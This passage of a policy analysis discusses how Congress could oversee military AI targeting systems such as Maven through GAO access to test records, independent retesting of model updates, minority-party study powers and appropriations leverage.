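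Companies also treat test results and details of their models as trade secrets. Field reports that both fiscal 2027 bills would by default let the government use and share technical data for government purposes. The Senate's version covers only noncommercial products, so it could miss a commercial language model that the department buys largely unmodified. A narrower rule requiring every contract for targeting software to let GAO inspect the logs and test results, under a duty of confidentiality, might be easier to pass. Suppliers might charge more or decline to sell, but a statute would give auditors a firmer claim to the records than a request that contractors must first discuss with the administration under November's executive order.

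Frequent updates can make a test result obsolete before a committee reads it. Independent testers could run every new version on the same set of cases and alert the committees if the results fell by more than an agreed amount. They would have to keep some cases hidden and replace them regularly, because developers might tune a model to cases they had seen. This work would need permanent staff, which an office with 45 civilian positions would struggle to spare. The department already tests each new version of Claude before installing it, so the committees could start by asking for those results.

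Party loyalty affects which questions members of Congress ask. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, Republicans have largely gone along with the administration because they fear primary opponents backed by the President. Warren and Norcross sent Hegseth 26 questions about the test office but could not compel him to answer because they were in the minority. After January, their party will control both chambers and will have its own incentive to look for failures and overlook successes.

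Annual reports required by law would arrive whichever party was in charge. Congress could also let each committee's senior minority member order a technical study on the same terms as the chair. Auditors would then get more requests than they could handle, some meant only to embarrass. But the subject isn't hopelessly partisan. A Republican-led committee requested GAO's audit of the test office, and a Republican senator asked about the steering committee.

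Executive refusal is the hardest problem. According to the War on the Rocks essay, the administration has responded to parts of the fiscal 2026 act by denying that Congress has the authority to limit its power, or by refusing outright to comply. The essay concludes that Congress has to enforce its laws through appropriations, oversight and even impeachment. The travel limits in the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill are a mild penalty, and an official might accept them rather than disclose an embarrassing error rate.

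Withholding all of Maven's money would be a much stronger threat, but it could harm troops who depend on the system. Congress could instead withhold only the money for adding users until the department answered the request, and leave the current system running. This would delay access for units that might benefit from the system.

That leverage depends on the money going through the annual bills. The administration wanted $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion defence request to pass in a separate budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Senate rules keep most provisions without a budgetary effect out of such bills, so members would find it hard to attach a reporting condition to that money. Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House defence appropriations subcommittee, objected at the April hearing that this kind of funding bypasses the process Congress uses for oversight.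 The Senate Appropriations Committee also wants core defence programs funded through the annual bills.
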